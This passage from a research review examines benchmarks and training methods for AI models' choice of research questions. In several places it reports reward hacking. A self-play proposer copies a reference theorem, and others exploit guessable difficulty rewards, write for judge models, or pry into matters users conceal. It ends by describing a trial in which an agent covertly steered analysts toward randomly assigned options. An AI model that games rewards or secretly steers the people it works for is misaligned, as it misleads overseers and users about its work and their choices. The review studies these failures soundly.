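5. For each question, retrieve the eight later papers whose titles and abstracts are most similar to it.
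6. Have a language model read those abstracts and label the question as answered, partly addressed, posed by others but still open, or not addressed. The model also records whether the papers supported or refuted the question's premise.

Mao applied this to research on the atmospheres of planets around other stars, with a cutoff at the end of 2020. A 2017 analysis had found surprisingly little water in the atmosphere of one such planet, HD 209458 b, and one question was whether the low figure was real or came from the analysis's assumptions. By 2025, three independent analyses had found an ordinary amount of water, so the question counted as answered and its premise as refuted.

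Mao then compared five ways of producing questions, with 125 questions from each.

| Source of the questions | Drew some later work | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program finds a disagreement between papers, and a model words it | 74% | 39% | 13% |
| A template asks whether a highly cited result holds | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| A program finds a disagreement, and a template words it | 77% | 25% | 2% |
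| A model reads abstracts and proposes questions | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| A template asks whether a random paper's result holds | 73% | 11% | 0% |

To find disagreements, a simple program looks for two abstracts about the same object, such as a planet, where one reports a substance and the other reports not finding it. GPT-4.1 then turns the conflict into a question. When the same model read a sample of abstracts and proposed what it considered the most valuable open questions, later papers addressed nearly all of them but answered only 15%, not significantly more than the share answered for questions about random papers.

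A likely explanation is that the model's own questions were too broad to settle. Only 5% of them named a specific object, compared with 95% of those that started from a disagreement. Astronomers can spend decades on "How do clouds form on hot planets?", while one good observation may answer "Does this planet have water?" The difference between 39% and 15% therefore partly reflects how narrow the questions were, and a narrow question isn't always a better one. For the 15%, the model was told to produce valuable questions, but not ones that astronomers could settle within about five years. The comparison would be fairer if the model were told to ask about one named planet and offer two possible answers.

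Memory is another possible explanation, since GPT-4.1's training data run to mid-2024 and include many of the "later" papers. Mao checked this by repeating the test with cutoffs in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024, using about 50 questions from each source at each cutoff. With the 2024 cutoff, the later papers date from 2025 and 2026, after the model's training data end. Those papers answered 32% of the questions that started from a disagreement and 16% of the model's own, so the difference doesn't depend on the model having read the answers.

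### Two raters who barely agreed

To check the labels, Mao had two human raters, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, label 90 of the questions independently. They gave the same label a little over 40% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions as before. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than luck gives 0. If two raters agree on 42% of cases and would agree on 30% by luck, kappa is (0.42 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.17, which is the value for the two human raters.

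There is so little agreement about what counts as "answered" that another rater could have produced a very different figure from 39%. Mao accepts this and relies only on comparisons in which the same judge labels every question. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo judged 40 questions from each of four sources and also put the disagreement-based questions ahead of the model's own. This is modest support, because these two judges used the label "answered" only two and four times in the set of 90.

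Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with each other (kappa 0.60) much more than either agreed with the professional team (0.21). A researcher who compared only the two models would have thought the labels fairly reliable. The main judge, GPT-4.1, was also somewhat lenient. When Mao gave it papers retrieved for a different question, it still reported relevant later work for 20% of the questions, compared with 74% when it had the right papers.

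Mao is the study's only author and tested only one field, where disagreements are unusually clear-cut. A program can easily spot that one team detected water and another didn't, but historians who disagree about the causes of a war seldom state their disagreement so clearly in their abstracts. In August 2026, Mao froze another 200 questions, to be compared in 2031 with papers from 2027 to 2030, which no current model can have read.

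*SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026) uses a similar approach in machine learning. Its program records the assumptions made in 1,044 papers, where their methods fail and which limitations recur. It then looks for patterns, such as several methods that fail under the same condition, and a small language model writes up the patterns that pass a check as research problems. Five AI judges scored these problems higher on most criteria than problems from an existing system using the same model. Models agree with one another more readily than with people, so comparing the problems with later papers would be a more convincing test.

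### Comparing models with a whole field

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) also let models search only papers published before a cutoff date, but they checked how closely the models' proposals resembled what researchers went on to publish. They collected papers from four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. Agents built on six language models searched these papers and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. Zhong and colleagues then compared each proposal's cited work, problem, motivation, approach and research plan with those of papers published between January and August 2026.

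Researchers don't duplicate one another's papers, so the benchmark uses the similarity among the 2026 papers, rather than a perfect match, as the human level. On average, the proposals reached 26% of that level for the papers they cited and 18% for their ideas.

The next table breaks down the ideas for one area, machine learning systems, when the researchers assigned each agent a topic. It gives the share of 2026 papers that had a match.

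| Part of the idea | Matched by another 2026 paper | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

In one example, the shared problem was that some language models consist of many parts, called experts, and slow down when they have to fetch one that isn't in fast memory. A 2026 paper describes retraining the model to reuse recent parts more often. One AI proposal used the same idea, while another would leave the model unchanged and predict which parts it would need.

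Zhong and colleagues conclude that models are closer to researchers on directions than on concrete approaches, and that the main weakness in the models' taste is in turning a direction into an approach. The figures support this only in part. Matches on approach are rare among researchers too, because an approach is more specific than a problem. Llama 4 Scout reached 35% of the human level in the table on problems and 22% on approaches, a much smaller drop than in the raw figures. In automated research, with no assigned topic, it reached 36% on problems and 75% on approaches.

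In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came close to the range of the field's directions mainly when someone else chose its topics. Zhong and colleagues counted the different tasks addressed in researchers' papers and in the same number of AI proposals. The papers covered 200 tasks. The proposals covered 192 when agents had assigned topics and could see one another's work, 125 when they had only the assigned topics, and 36 when they were free to choose. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) likewise reports that ideas from several models cluster around connecting existing lines of work and combining methods, while human papers spread more widely.

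A proposal that matches no 2026 paper could still be a good idea that researchers had missed. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers assess 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. Half of the proposals had a counterpart among the papers. On a 0 to 100 scale of expected success, the papers scored about 71, proposals with a counterpart scored 54, and those without one scored 47. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that the unmatched proposals were weaker rather than overlooked.

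That seems right on average, but matched proposals scored only 39 on the overall rating, compared with 38 for unmatched ones. The comparison with papers also favored the papers, because their authors had already done the research and could leave out whatever had failed. Reviewers could often tell proposals from papers, and labeled 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers as AI-generated.

The results for individual models suggest that matching researchers' ideas is different from having good ideas. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, yet reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and received the highest rating of the six models, 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. The six models included inexpensive ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but none of the strongest from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

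### Recognizing a good question

A model that mostly proposes poor questions could still be useful if it recognized good ones, since it could write a thousand and keep the best ten. Several benchmarks test this ability separately by giving models questions or proposals to judge.

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to think about math contest problems for at least a minute each and rate how interesting and how difficult they were, from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same 18 problems. The squared correlation between a model's average interest ratings and people's average interest ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. It was 0.72 between two random halves of the human group, so some models predicted the average human interest rating about as well as other people did.

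The models matched people much less closely in other respects. For reasoning models, ratings of interest and difficulty had a squared correlation of at least 0.9, almost as if "interesting" meant "hard". The average for individual people was 0.47. Most models also failed to reproduce how much people's ratings vary. If half of a group rates a problem 90 and the other half rates it 10, a model that always answers 50 matches the average but no individual rating. Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad about what makes a problem interesting, and the models' reasons matched theirs only weakly. All of these results concern puzzles designed to be solvable, and a research question may not be.

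Research proposals are harder to judge, even for experts. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built TASTE, a benchmark of proposals for research on AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them. At first, two researchers comparing the same two proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68% for the preferences they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time.

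The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and the other 18 were close to chance. If all 19 had been guessing, the chance that at least one would reach 60% could be as high as about 40%. But Claude Fable 5 improved steadily, from 48% to 60%, as it was given more time to reason, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

Baig and colleagues found that the models erred partly because they gave too much weight to the problem as presented, an error that resembles their behavior on KWBench. Each proposal answered a prompt that described a research difficulty. The researchers told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models did so anyway. When the researchers removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt.

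A reader of the *TASTE* post objected that neither the models nor the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers initially had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A grant review panel would normally take longer, and its members might agree more.

*TastyBench* separates strategic taste (choosing a good problem or noticing an anomaly worth following up) from tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting results). To test strategic taste, it ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by how quickly they gained citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 read pairs of summaries and recommended which project to pursue, but their choices predicted the ranking poorly. *TastyBench* calls citation speed a flawed measure, since it may reflect authors' fame or computing budgets. It also has no results for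 human researchers, who may predict citation speed just as poorly.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine learning conference, along with the reviewers' soundness scores. According to Zhong and colleagues, models in this test rated unsound ideas as sound. Soundness is closer to tactical taste, because a proposal can use a valid method to answer an unimportant question.

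### A question that its field ignored

These benchmarks rely on expert ratings, citations, later work on the question, and agreement with what researchers published. All four depend on how a field responds, and that response can be mistaken. In 1866, Gregor Mendel published experiments on the proportions in which the traits of pea plants reappear in later generations. He wrote to Carl Nägeli, a leading botanist, who was unconvinced. Few scientists cited the paper until 1900, when others arrived at the same results, which became the basis of genetics.

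Suppose a model had proposed Mendel's question in 1850, and researchers had scored it with each yardstick.

| Yardstick | Benchmarks | Likely score for Mendel's question |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | TASTE, SoundnessBench | Low, if the experts shared Nägeli's view |
| Citations | TastyBench | None, because the sample includes only papers with at least 20 citations |
| Later work on the question | Historical backtesting | "Not addressed" up to 1865, and "answered" from 1866 if the search finds his paper |
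| Agreement with published work | IdeaTaste | No match up to 1865, then a match with one paper among many |

Backtesting is the most lenient of the four, because one obscure paper is enough to answer a question. But a question that nobody takes up gets no credit, and Mao warns that a lack of attention doesn't show that a question was bad. One of Mao's questions was about carbon dioxide on the planets of the star TRAPPIST-1, and astronomers could not begin to answer it until the James Webb Space Telescope was working. If the telescope had launched five years later, the question would have counted as ignored. A longer window helps in such cases, but the window for Mendel's question would have had to be half a century long to show how much it mattered.

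Of the four, only expert ratings can reward a question before anyone has worked on it. But the filters that make them reliable may remove the most original questions. Baig and colleagues had good reason to drop proposals that their raters felt unsure about, since a benchmark needs labels that other experts will accept. Experts are likely to feel unsure, though, about a question unlike any they have seen.

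IdeaTaste would give Mendel's question almost no credit for matching, which is why Zhong and colleagues added the blind review. The review included 48 proposals without a human counterpart, enough to estimate their average quality but too few to reliably find rare outstanding ones. If one unmatched proposal in a hundred were outstanding, a random sample of 48 would have a 62% chance of containing none. Even if the sample included one, the reviewers would have to recognize it.

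Another way to find out is to carry out some of the ignored proposals. Fujimura cites a study in which experts judged models' research ideas more novel than those of human researchers, and a follow-up in which that advantage disappeared once people had executed the ideas. Executing thousands of proposals is normally impractical, but Fujimura's agents had 12 hours on one laptop to get from a blank page to a first draft. In fields where that is possible, researchers could test a random sample of the questions that scored low on every measure. This would show which questions have clear answers, though someone would still have to judge whether those answers were worth having.

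## Can question choice be taught to people or trained into models?

Researchers have evaluated creativity courses for about fifty years, but have only recently begun training language models to choose questions. In both cases, someone first has to decide what counts as a good question, so that a teacher can grade it or a program can reward it.

### Creativity courses

*The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance* (Sio and Lortie-Forgues, 2024) combined 169 studies of courses meant to make people more creative. Such studies typically give one group a course, then compare its scores on creativity tests with those of an untrained group. On average, the trained people scored 0.53 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical trainee did better than about 70% of untrained people.

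But journals more readily publish studies that find an effect, and small studies often find large effects by luck. An influential 2004 meta-analysis by Scott and colleagues put the average effect at 0.64, but its studies had only about 60 participants each. Sio and Lortie-Forgues included 48 unpublished studies and used several statistical methods to correct for any others that were missing. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.29 to 0.32, which would put a typical trainee ahead of about 62% of untrained people. These estimates are well above 0.16, the average effect in a review of 747 trials of educational programs. However, many of the creativity studies had weak designs, which probably inflated even the corrected figures.

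The tests mostly scored ideas, solutions and creative products. Because problem finding and creativity correlate at only about 0.22, a course could raise these scores without making anyone better at choosing questions.

Few studies have trained problem construction itself. In *The Effect of Problem Construction on Team Process and Creativity* (2018), Reiter-Palmon and Murugavel had student teams work on a real-world problem. Teams that worked on constructing the problem produced more original ideas, were more satisfied, and had less conflict than teams that did not. This is good evidence that the activity helps. But the teams were instructed to do it, which resembles adding a hint to a prompt, and the study doesn't show that the students would question the next problem without being told to.

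Basadur, Graen and Scandura (1985), in *Improving Attitudes Toward Creative Problem Solving Among Manufacturing Engineers*, gave people a full course but studied its effect on their attitudes. An engineer can come to believe in defining problems carefully and still define them badly. In 2007, *The impact of training on the formulation of ill-structured problems* noted that there had been little controlled experimentation on techniques for structuring such problems. A convincing experiment would compare, some months after the course, how often trained and untrained people notice a problem that nobody has pointed out.

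### Rewarding a question for what its answer adds

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train models to ask questions. The model tries each task several times, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward therefore has to measure what makes a question good.

One way to train a model to choose good questions is to measure how much the answer to each question helps. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained models on questions about tables of company finances. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. Language models often pick one reading, or mix the two, when they should ask which year the user means. The training data contained 15,087 questions, each labelled as ambiguous or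 not and paired with its correct answer. GPT-4o played the user, with access to the intended meaning.

A clarifying question earns a reward in proportion to

log P(y | the user's reply) − log P(y | no reply),

where y is the correct answer and P is the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to it. Suppose the copy gives the correct figure a 20% chance without the reply and an 80% chance with it. The question then scores log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. "Could you provide more context?" scores about zero if the user just repeats the request. CruxBench gives credit for moving a belief in either direction, but here the belief has to move toward the correct answer.

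This reward has no effect on attempts in which the model asks nothing. Li and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 0.3 for asking when the request is ambiguous, and a penalty of 0.3 for not asking when it is ambiguous or asking when it is clear. The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| What training rewarded | Answer score (0 to 1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
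|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Correct answers and informative questions | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Correct answers and asking at the right time | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Prompting worked much less well. An untrained model that was free to choose between asking and answering asked clarifying questions about 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the differences are large. The fully trained model still asks too often. If 16% of requests are ambiguous, as in the full dataset, about 61% of its clarifying questions concern requests that were already clear.

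The reward is also calculated as if the user's question were the right one. Suppose an accountant wants the carryforward figure to work out next year's tax, and most of the losses are about to expire. The most useful question would be whether he needs the total or only the part the company can still use. His reply might not make the model any more likely to give the figure in the answer key, in which case asking would add nothing to the reward, or lower it by 0.3 if the request was labeled clear.

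A model could also earn the reward without clarifying anything. The simulated user knows the intended question and can see the table, so a model that asked "Which figure do you think it is?" might get the answer, which real users usually would not know. Simpler rewards are even easier to exploit. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) rewards a question if the reply reveals any of the information the researchers have hidden, so "What else should I know?" might succeed on nearly every task. *RPS* (2026) describes a reward for how much more accurate each exchange makes the model's picture of a user, including things the user has concealed. A model could raise that score by prying into matters unrelated to the user's request.

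Questions take up time, too. Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Language Model*, included this cost in a method that needs no training. Their model considers several actions, such as asking a patient a question or ordering a test, and simulates what each might reveal. It then picks the one with the highest value of

expected reduction in entropy − λ × cost,

where λ sets how much the cost matters. In simulated diagnosis, this worked better than other ways of choosing. Like other formulas for a question's value, though, it gives no credit to a question for bringing an unsuspected disease to mind.

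### Rewarding a problem for being hard but solvable

In self-play, a proposer sets problems, a solver attempts them, and a program checks the solutions. Developers use this mainly to give the solver unlimited practice, but the proposer also learns which problems to set.

*CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward for the proposer, used in a 2025 system called Absolute Zero. If a share s of the solver's attempts succeed, the proposer receives

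r = 1 − s, when 0 < s < 1.

The proposer gets no reward, or a penalty, for problems that the solver always or never solves. If two attempts in eight succeed, the reward is 0.75. As the solver improves, old problems become easy and bring less reward, so the proposer has to find harder ones. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which also scores each proposed task using eight attempts, describes the result as an automatic curriculum.

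If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸,

which is highest when p is about 26%. A proposer can reach that rate without teaching the solver anything. It could write a long, scrambled calculation and ask for the remainder after division by four. If the solver can't follow the calculation, it guesses, and is right 25% of the time. The proposer's expected reward is then 0.65, almost exactly the maximum. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently intelligent proposer has several dominant strategies that leave the solver learning nothing useful.

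*CompassPlay* tries to reward a proposer directly for posing problems that are useful to a solver. For each problem, the system calculates how a small training step on its solution would change the solver, and compares this with the change that would help most on a set of reference problems. The reward is higher when the two changes are closer in direction. In one experiment, the solver practiced on coding problems, while the reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw.

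| What the proposer was rewarded for | Coding accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model before self-play | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Nothing (only the solver was rewarded) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Usefulness for the reference problems | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Most of the improvement came from practice, regardless of how the proposer chose the problems. Rewarding the proposer for difficult problems added about two points in coding and nothing in mathematics, though the comparison version without a proposer reward was run only once. Rewarding it for useful problems did better in both subjects, but in mathematics the 2.7-point advantage over rewarding difficulty is slightly smaller than the spread among the usefulness reward's own three runs.

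In a second experiment, on proving theorems, the proposer readily found a shortcut. The reference was the proof of a theorem that the proposer could see, and the best way to match that proof was to propose the same theorem again. By the 75th round of training, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. At one checkpoint, 77.5% were identical apart from the names. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty brought the copying rate below 0.5%. With that change, the solver proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 when the proposer was rewarded for difficulty, and it reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time.

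All these rewards depend on a program that can recognize a correct solution. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) discusses rewards that need no known answer, such as one for agreeing with the majority of a model's own attempts, but a solver can earn this reward by making the same mistake every time. A more basic limit is that self-play rewards problems for being good practice, whether or not anyone wants the answers. A proposer could earn the highest rewards without ever setting a problem that a mathematician would care about. The reference problems supply some purpose, but a person chose them.

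### Learning from citations

Citations are a large record of what researchers found worth building on. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used them to train two kinds of model in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They drew 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million published through 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations than the other.

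The first model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, reasons about them, and predicts which paper has more citations. It is trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In tests, an answer counts only if the model picks the right paper in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. On 1,000 test pairs, training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, an open model, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training.

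The second model, Scientific Thinker, reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up idea. It writes several ideas for each paper, and Scientific Judge compares every pair of them. The reward is the share of these contests that an idea wins,

rᵢ = (number of wins) / (G − 1),

where G is the number of ideas in the group. In a group of eight, an idea that beats five others earns 5/7, or about 0.71.

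Tong and colleagues evaluated the ideas by having GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on which idea in each pair had the higher potential impact. The larger Scientific Thinker beat its untrained version on 81.5% of papers. However, when the judge used in training was an ordinary small model that had never learned from citations, the trained version still beat the untrained one on 73.0%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to write proposals that language models rate highly. No one carried out the ideas, and no human researcher rated them.

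A model could game a citation reward by following fashion. For example, it could learn that papers on language models get cited, and add a language model to every proposal. Pairing papers from the same field and period reduces this risk. In further tests, Tong and colleagues matched papers by topic, or by linked researcher and the quarter in which they appeared. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so Scientific Judge had learned more than which topics and authors are popular. But these tests measure how well it predicts citations, not what happens when another model searches for proposals it will rate highly.

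Abstracts can also mislead a judge. A published abstract normally reports something the researchers did, but the abstract of a new idea can promise any result, so a judge that has learned to favor impressive findings may favor imaginary ones too.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) objects to any use of citations, arguing that they reflect visibility and prestige more than quality. It instead compares models' choices with those of the researchers who wrote 19 recent papers. Each model read a paper's goal and results, then chose between a next step its authors had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. Each pair was shown in both orders, and eight models chose the authors' option both times for 45.0% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs. In a pilot, ten people chose it in 58 of 95 answers, though each person saw the options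 in only one order.

Trehan and Chopra did not train models on these choices and don't treat the authors as objectively right. Using the choices as a reward would soon cause problems, because a program can score well without judging which direction is better. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' option was worded more like the description of the paper than the alternative was. A program that always chose the more similar option would score 80%, higher than any of the models.

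Using other benchmarks' scores as training rewards would also teach models bad habits. Since announcements move prices, a model trained on CruxBench might ask about every scheduled press conference. A model trained on Mao's backtest might ask only narrow questions that are easy to settle, such as whether each of many planets has water in its atmosphere.

### Learning one person's taste

A citation count combines the judgments of thousands of people who may want different things. In two studies from late 2026, researchers tried to learn individual preferences instead.

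For *TIGER* (2026), Gu, Lin and colleagues collected 400 requests for research ideas and had five language models answer each one. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2, and three language models rated them too. The team then trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores, to predict which of two ideas that rater would prefer. The table shows how well the reward models predicted the two PhD researchers' preferences.

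| Whose ratings the reward model learned from | Accuracy for researcher 1 | Accuracy for researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each researcher's own ratings worked best, but the other researcher's were nearly as good. The language models' ratings were much worse, and those of Claude Haiku 4.5 were little or no better than chance. Some of this difference may be because the reward models trained on language models' ratings were also given a literature review. Still, the difference is a reason to distrust evaluations of research ideas judged only by language models, as Scientific Thinker's were.

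Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a small model to write ideas. They expected it to learn to game the reward with polished descriptions, repackaged literature or claims about experiments that no one had run. To prevent this, another model rewrote each idea in neutral language before scoring, and the reward became

R = predicted preference − penalties,

with penalties for unsupported claims, lack of novelty, impractical or unimportant studies, incoherence, bad formatting and excessive length. These precautions mattered more than the personal preferences. GPT-5.6 Terra, judging ideas from the model trained on its own ratings, preferred the full version to one trained without the quality penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons, and to one trained without its preferences in 51.

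The two human researchers compared ideas from their own models with ideas from GPT-4.1. One preferred their own models' ideas in 19 of 30 cases, and the other did in 17 of 30. Even the combined result, 36 of 60, could easily be due to chance.

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn a person's taste from far fewer judgments. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 choices between pairs of proposals, and the system then had to predict ten more. The system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. It starts with general weights for these criteria and rules for special cases, then adjusts both to fit each person's choices.

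Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, so a single ranking can't suit both. Yet the personal adjustments helped very little. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to choices the researcher felt sure about, the general version scored 0.680 and the personal version 0.693, a difference of roughly one choice out of 70. Fifteen comparisons may be too few to learn how people's tastes differ.

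Training a model on one researcher's taste avoids the pull of fashion, but the model can learn her biases too. If she dislikes proposals that challenge her earlier work, the model will stop making them, and she would probably be pleased with its suggestions.

### Do the gains carry over?

A model that has learned to ask which year a user means may be no better at noticing that a company is paying people to create bugs. Whether training on one kind of question helps with another is therefore at least as important as how much it helps with the first.

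The best evidence of transfer comes from Scientific Judge. Training Qwen3-30B on citations raised its accuracy from 76.8% to 88.5% at predicting which of two conference papers had received better reviews. Its accuracy on papers published in 2025, after the period covered by the training data, rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. Tong and colleagues also trained versions on computer science papers alone and tested them in other fields. The table gives their accuracy in physics.

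| Model | Before training | Trained on computer science only | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.8% | 60.6% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.3% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

Training on computer science gave the first two models about 39% of the gain they got from training on all fields, and gave the third model nearly all of it. Part of any gain may come from learning to ignore the order of the two papers, which would help in every field but has little to do with taste.

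However, the task in all these tests is to pick which of two finished abstracts the research community liked better. The work on clarifying questions offers weaker evidence. Li and colleagues got good results on two other datasets, but they trained a new model on each, so only the method transferred. When they gave the model trained on financial tables two sets of general knowledge questions, it asked for clarification in 5.6% and 9.4% of cases. This suggests that it had not learned to ask all the time, but doesn't show that it would ask good questions about unfamiliar problems.

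Attempts to train models to behave well also provide some indirect evidence. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on it but not their results in separate audits. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

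These findings are about conduct, and choosing questions may work differently. If they do apply, a developer who rewards a model for passing tests of question choice may get a model that chooses good questions on those tests but rarely elsewhere. Training the model to explain to people why their question is the wrong one might improve its choices in more situations, but that is a guess.

Another difficulty is that these rewards apply only after someone has given the model a request, a paper or an instruction to set a problem. Su (2026), in *Autonomous Question Formation for Large Language Model–Driven AI Systems*, studied agents that had no assigned task and had to find enough food in a small simulated world. Agents prompted to consider their surroundings went hungry less often than agents prompted to consider only their own condition. Prompting them to consider the other agents as well reduced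 hunger by more than 60% over 20 simulated days. But each prompt told the agents what to consider, so the result mostly shows that good hints help.

Researchers could test for transfer more directly by running a model on KWBench before and after training it to ask clarifying questions or predict citations. They would also need to give a copy of the model the same amount of unrelated training, because practice at reasoning might raise the pass rate by itself.

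## Who should set the question when people work with AI?

People sometimes agree easily on the right question. Once they learn that a company is paying programmers to find bugs they wrote themselves, nearly everyone would agree that praising the scheme misses the point. But in public policy and much research, people can agree on every fact and still want to ask different questions, because a question determines whose concerns count and which remedies people consider.

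### One bus budget, three questions

Suppose the town of Eastmere has an extra $2 million a year to spend on buses, and three councillors each propose a question for the planning staff. Asha asks how to speed up journeys for people who already ride. Ben asks how to get drivers out of their cars. Carol asks how people without cars could reach places they can't reach now. All three questions are sensible, and each would lead to a different plan.

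| Plan | Time saved for current riders, per day | Drivers who switch to the bus | New trips by people without cars, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| More buses on the busiest routes | 300 hours | 30 | 10 |
| Commuter buses from the suburbs | 20 hours | 600 | 0 |
| Evening buses to outlying estates | 0 hours | 5 | 160 |

Facts could show that Ben's question is a poor guide to spending this money, however much traffic matters. The 600 is a forecast. Suppose a similar town ran the same commuter service for a year and only 20 drivers switched. If Eastmere's drivers would do the same, no plan in the table would take more than about 30 cars off the road. Ben could still care about traffic, and might ask about parking charges instead.

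No finding of that kind settles the matter between Asha and Carol. Compared with evening buses, more buses on the busiest routes would save riders 300 hours a day but provide 150 fewer trips. The council should choose evening buses if it thinks one of those trips is worth more than 300 / 150 = 2 hours of other riders' time. Facts help here too, such as whether people would use the trips for night shifts or for the cinema. But two councillors who know all of this could still disagree, with one valuing a trip at one hour and the other at four. An economist could convert both columns into dollars, but she would have to make the same judgment to pick the conversion rate.

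All three questions also leave out the people who live beside the bus depot and breathe the exhaust, and none would lead the staff to check whether taxi vouchers could serve the estates more cheaply.

The hospital algorithm involved the same mixture of facts and values. Medical records could show that cost was a poor stand-in for illness, but not how much weight a hospital should give to saving money.

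If Eastmere's staff ask an AI system to draft the table, its choice of columns may affect the decision more than its arithmetic does.

### An experiment with a coin flip

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured how much an AI agent influences choices like these in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty professionals trained in causal inference (estimating what caused what) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyze data for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to expand or end it.

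The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4% but didn't define "productivity", according to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The analysts had to define it themselves and make three other choices. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
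| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Levels of productivity, adjusted for differences between farms |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members' farms |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. Some of the choices also involve value judgments. Weighting every farm equally gives a smallholder as much influence on the average as a large estate, while weighting by production makes the average mostly reflect what happens on the estates.

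For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly favored the other option. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip or the instructions.

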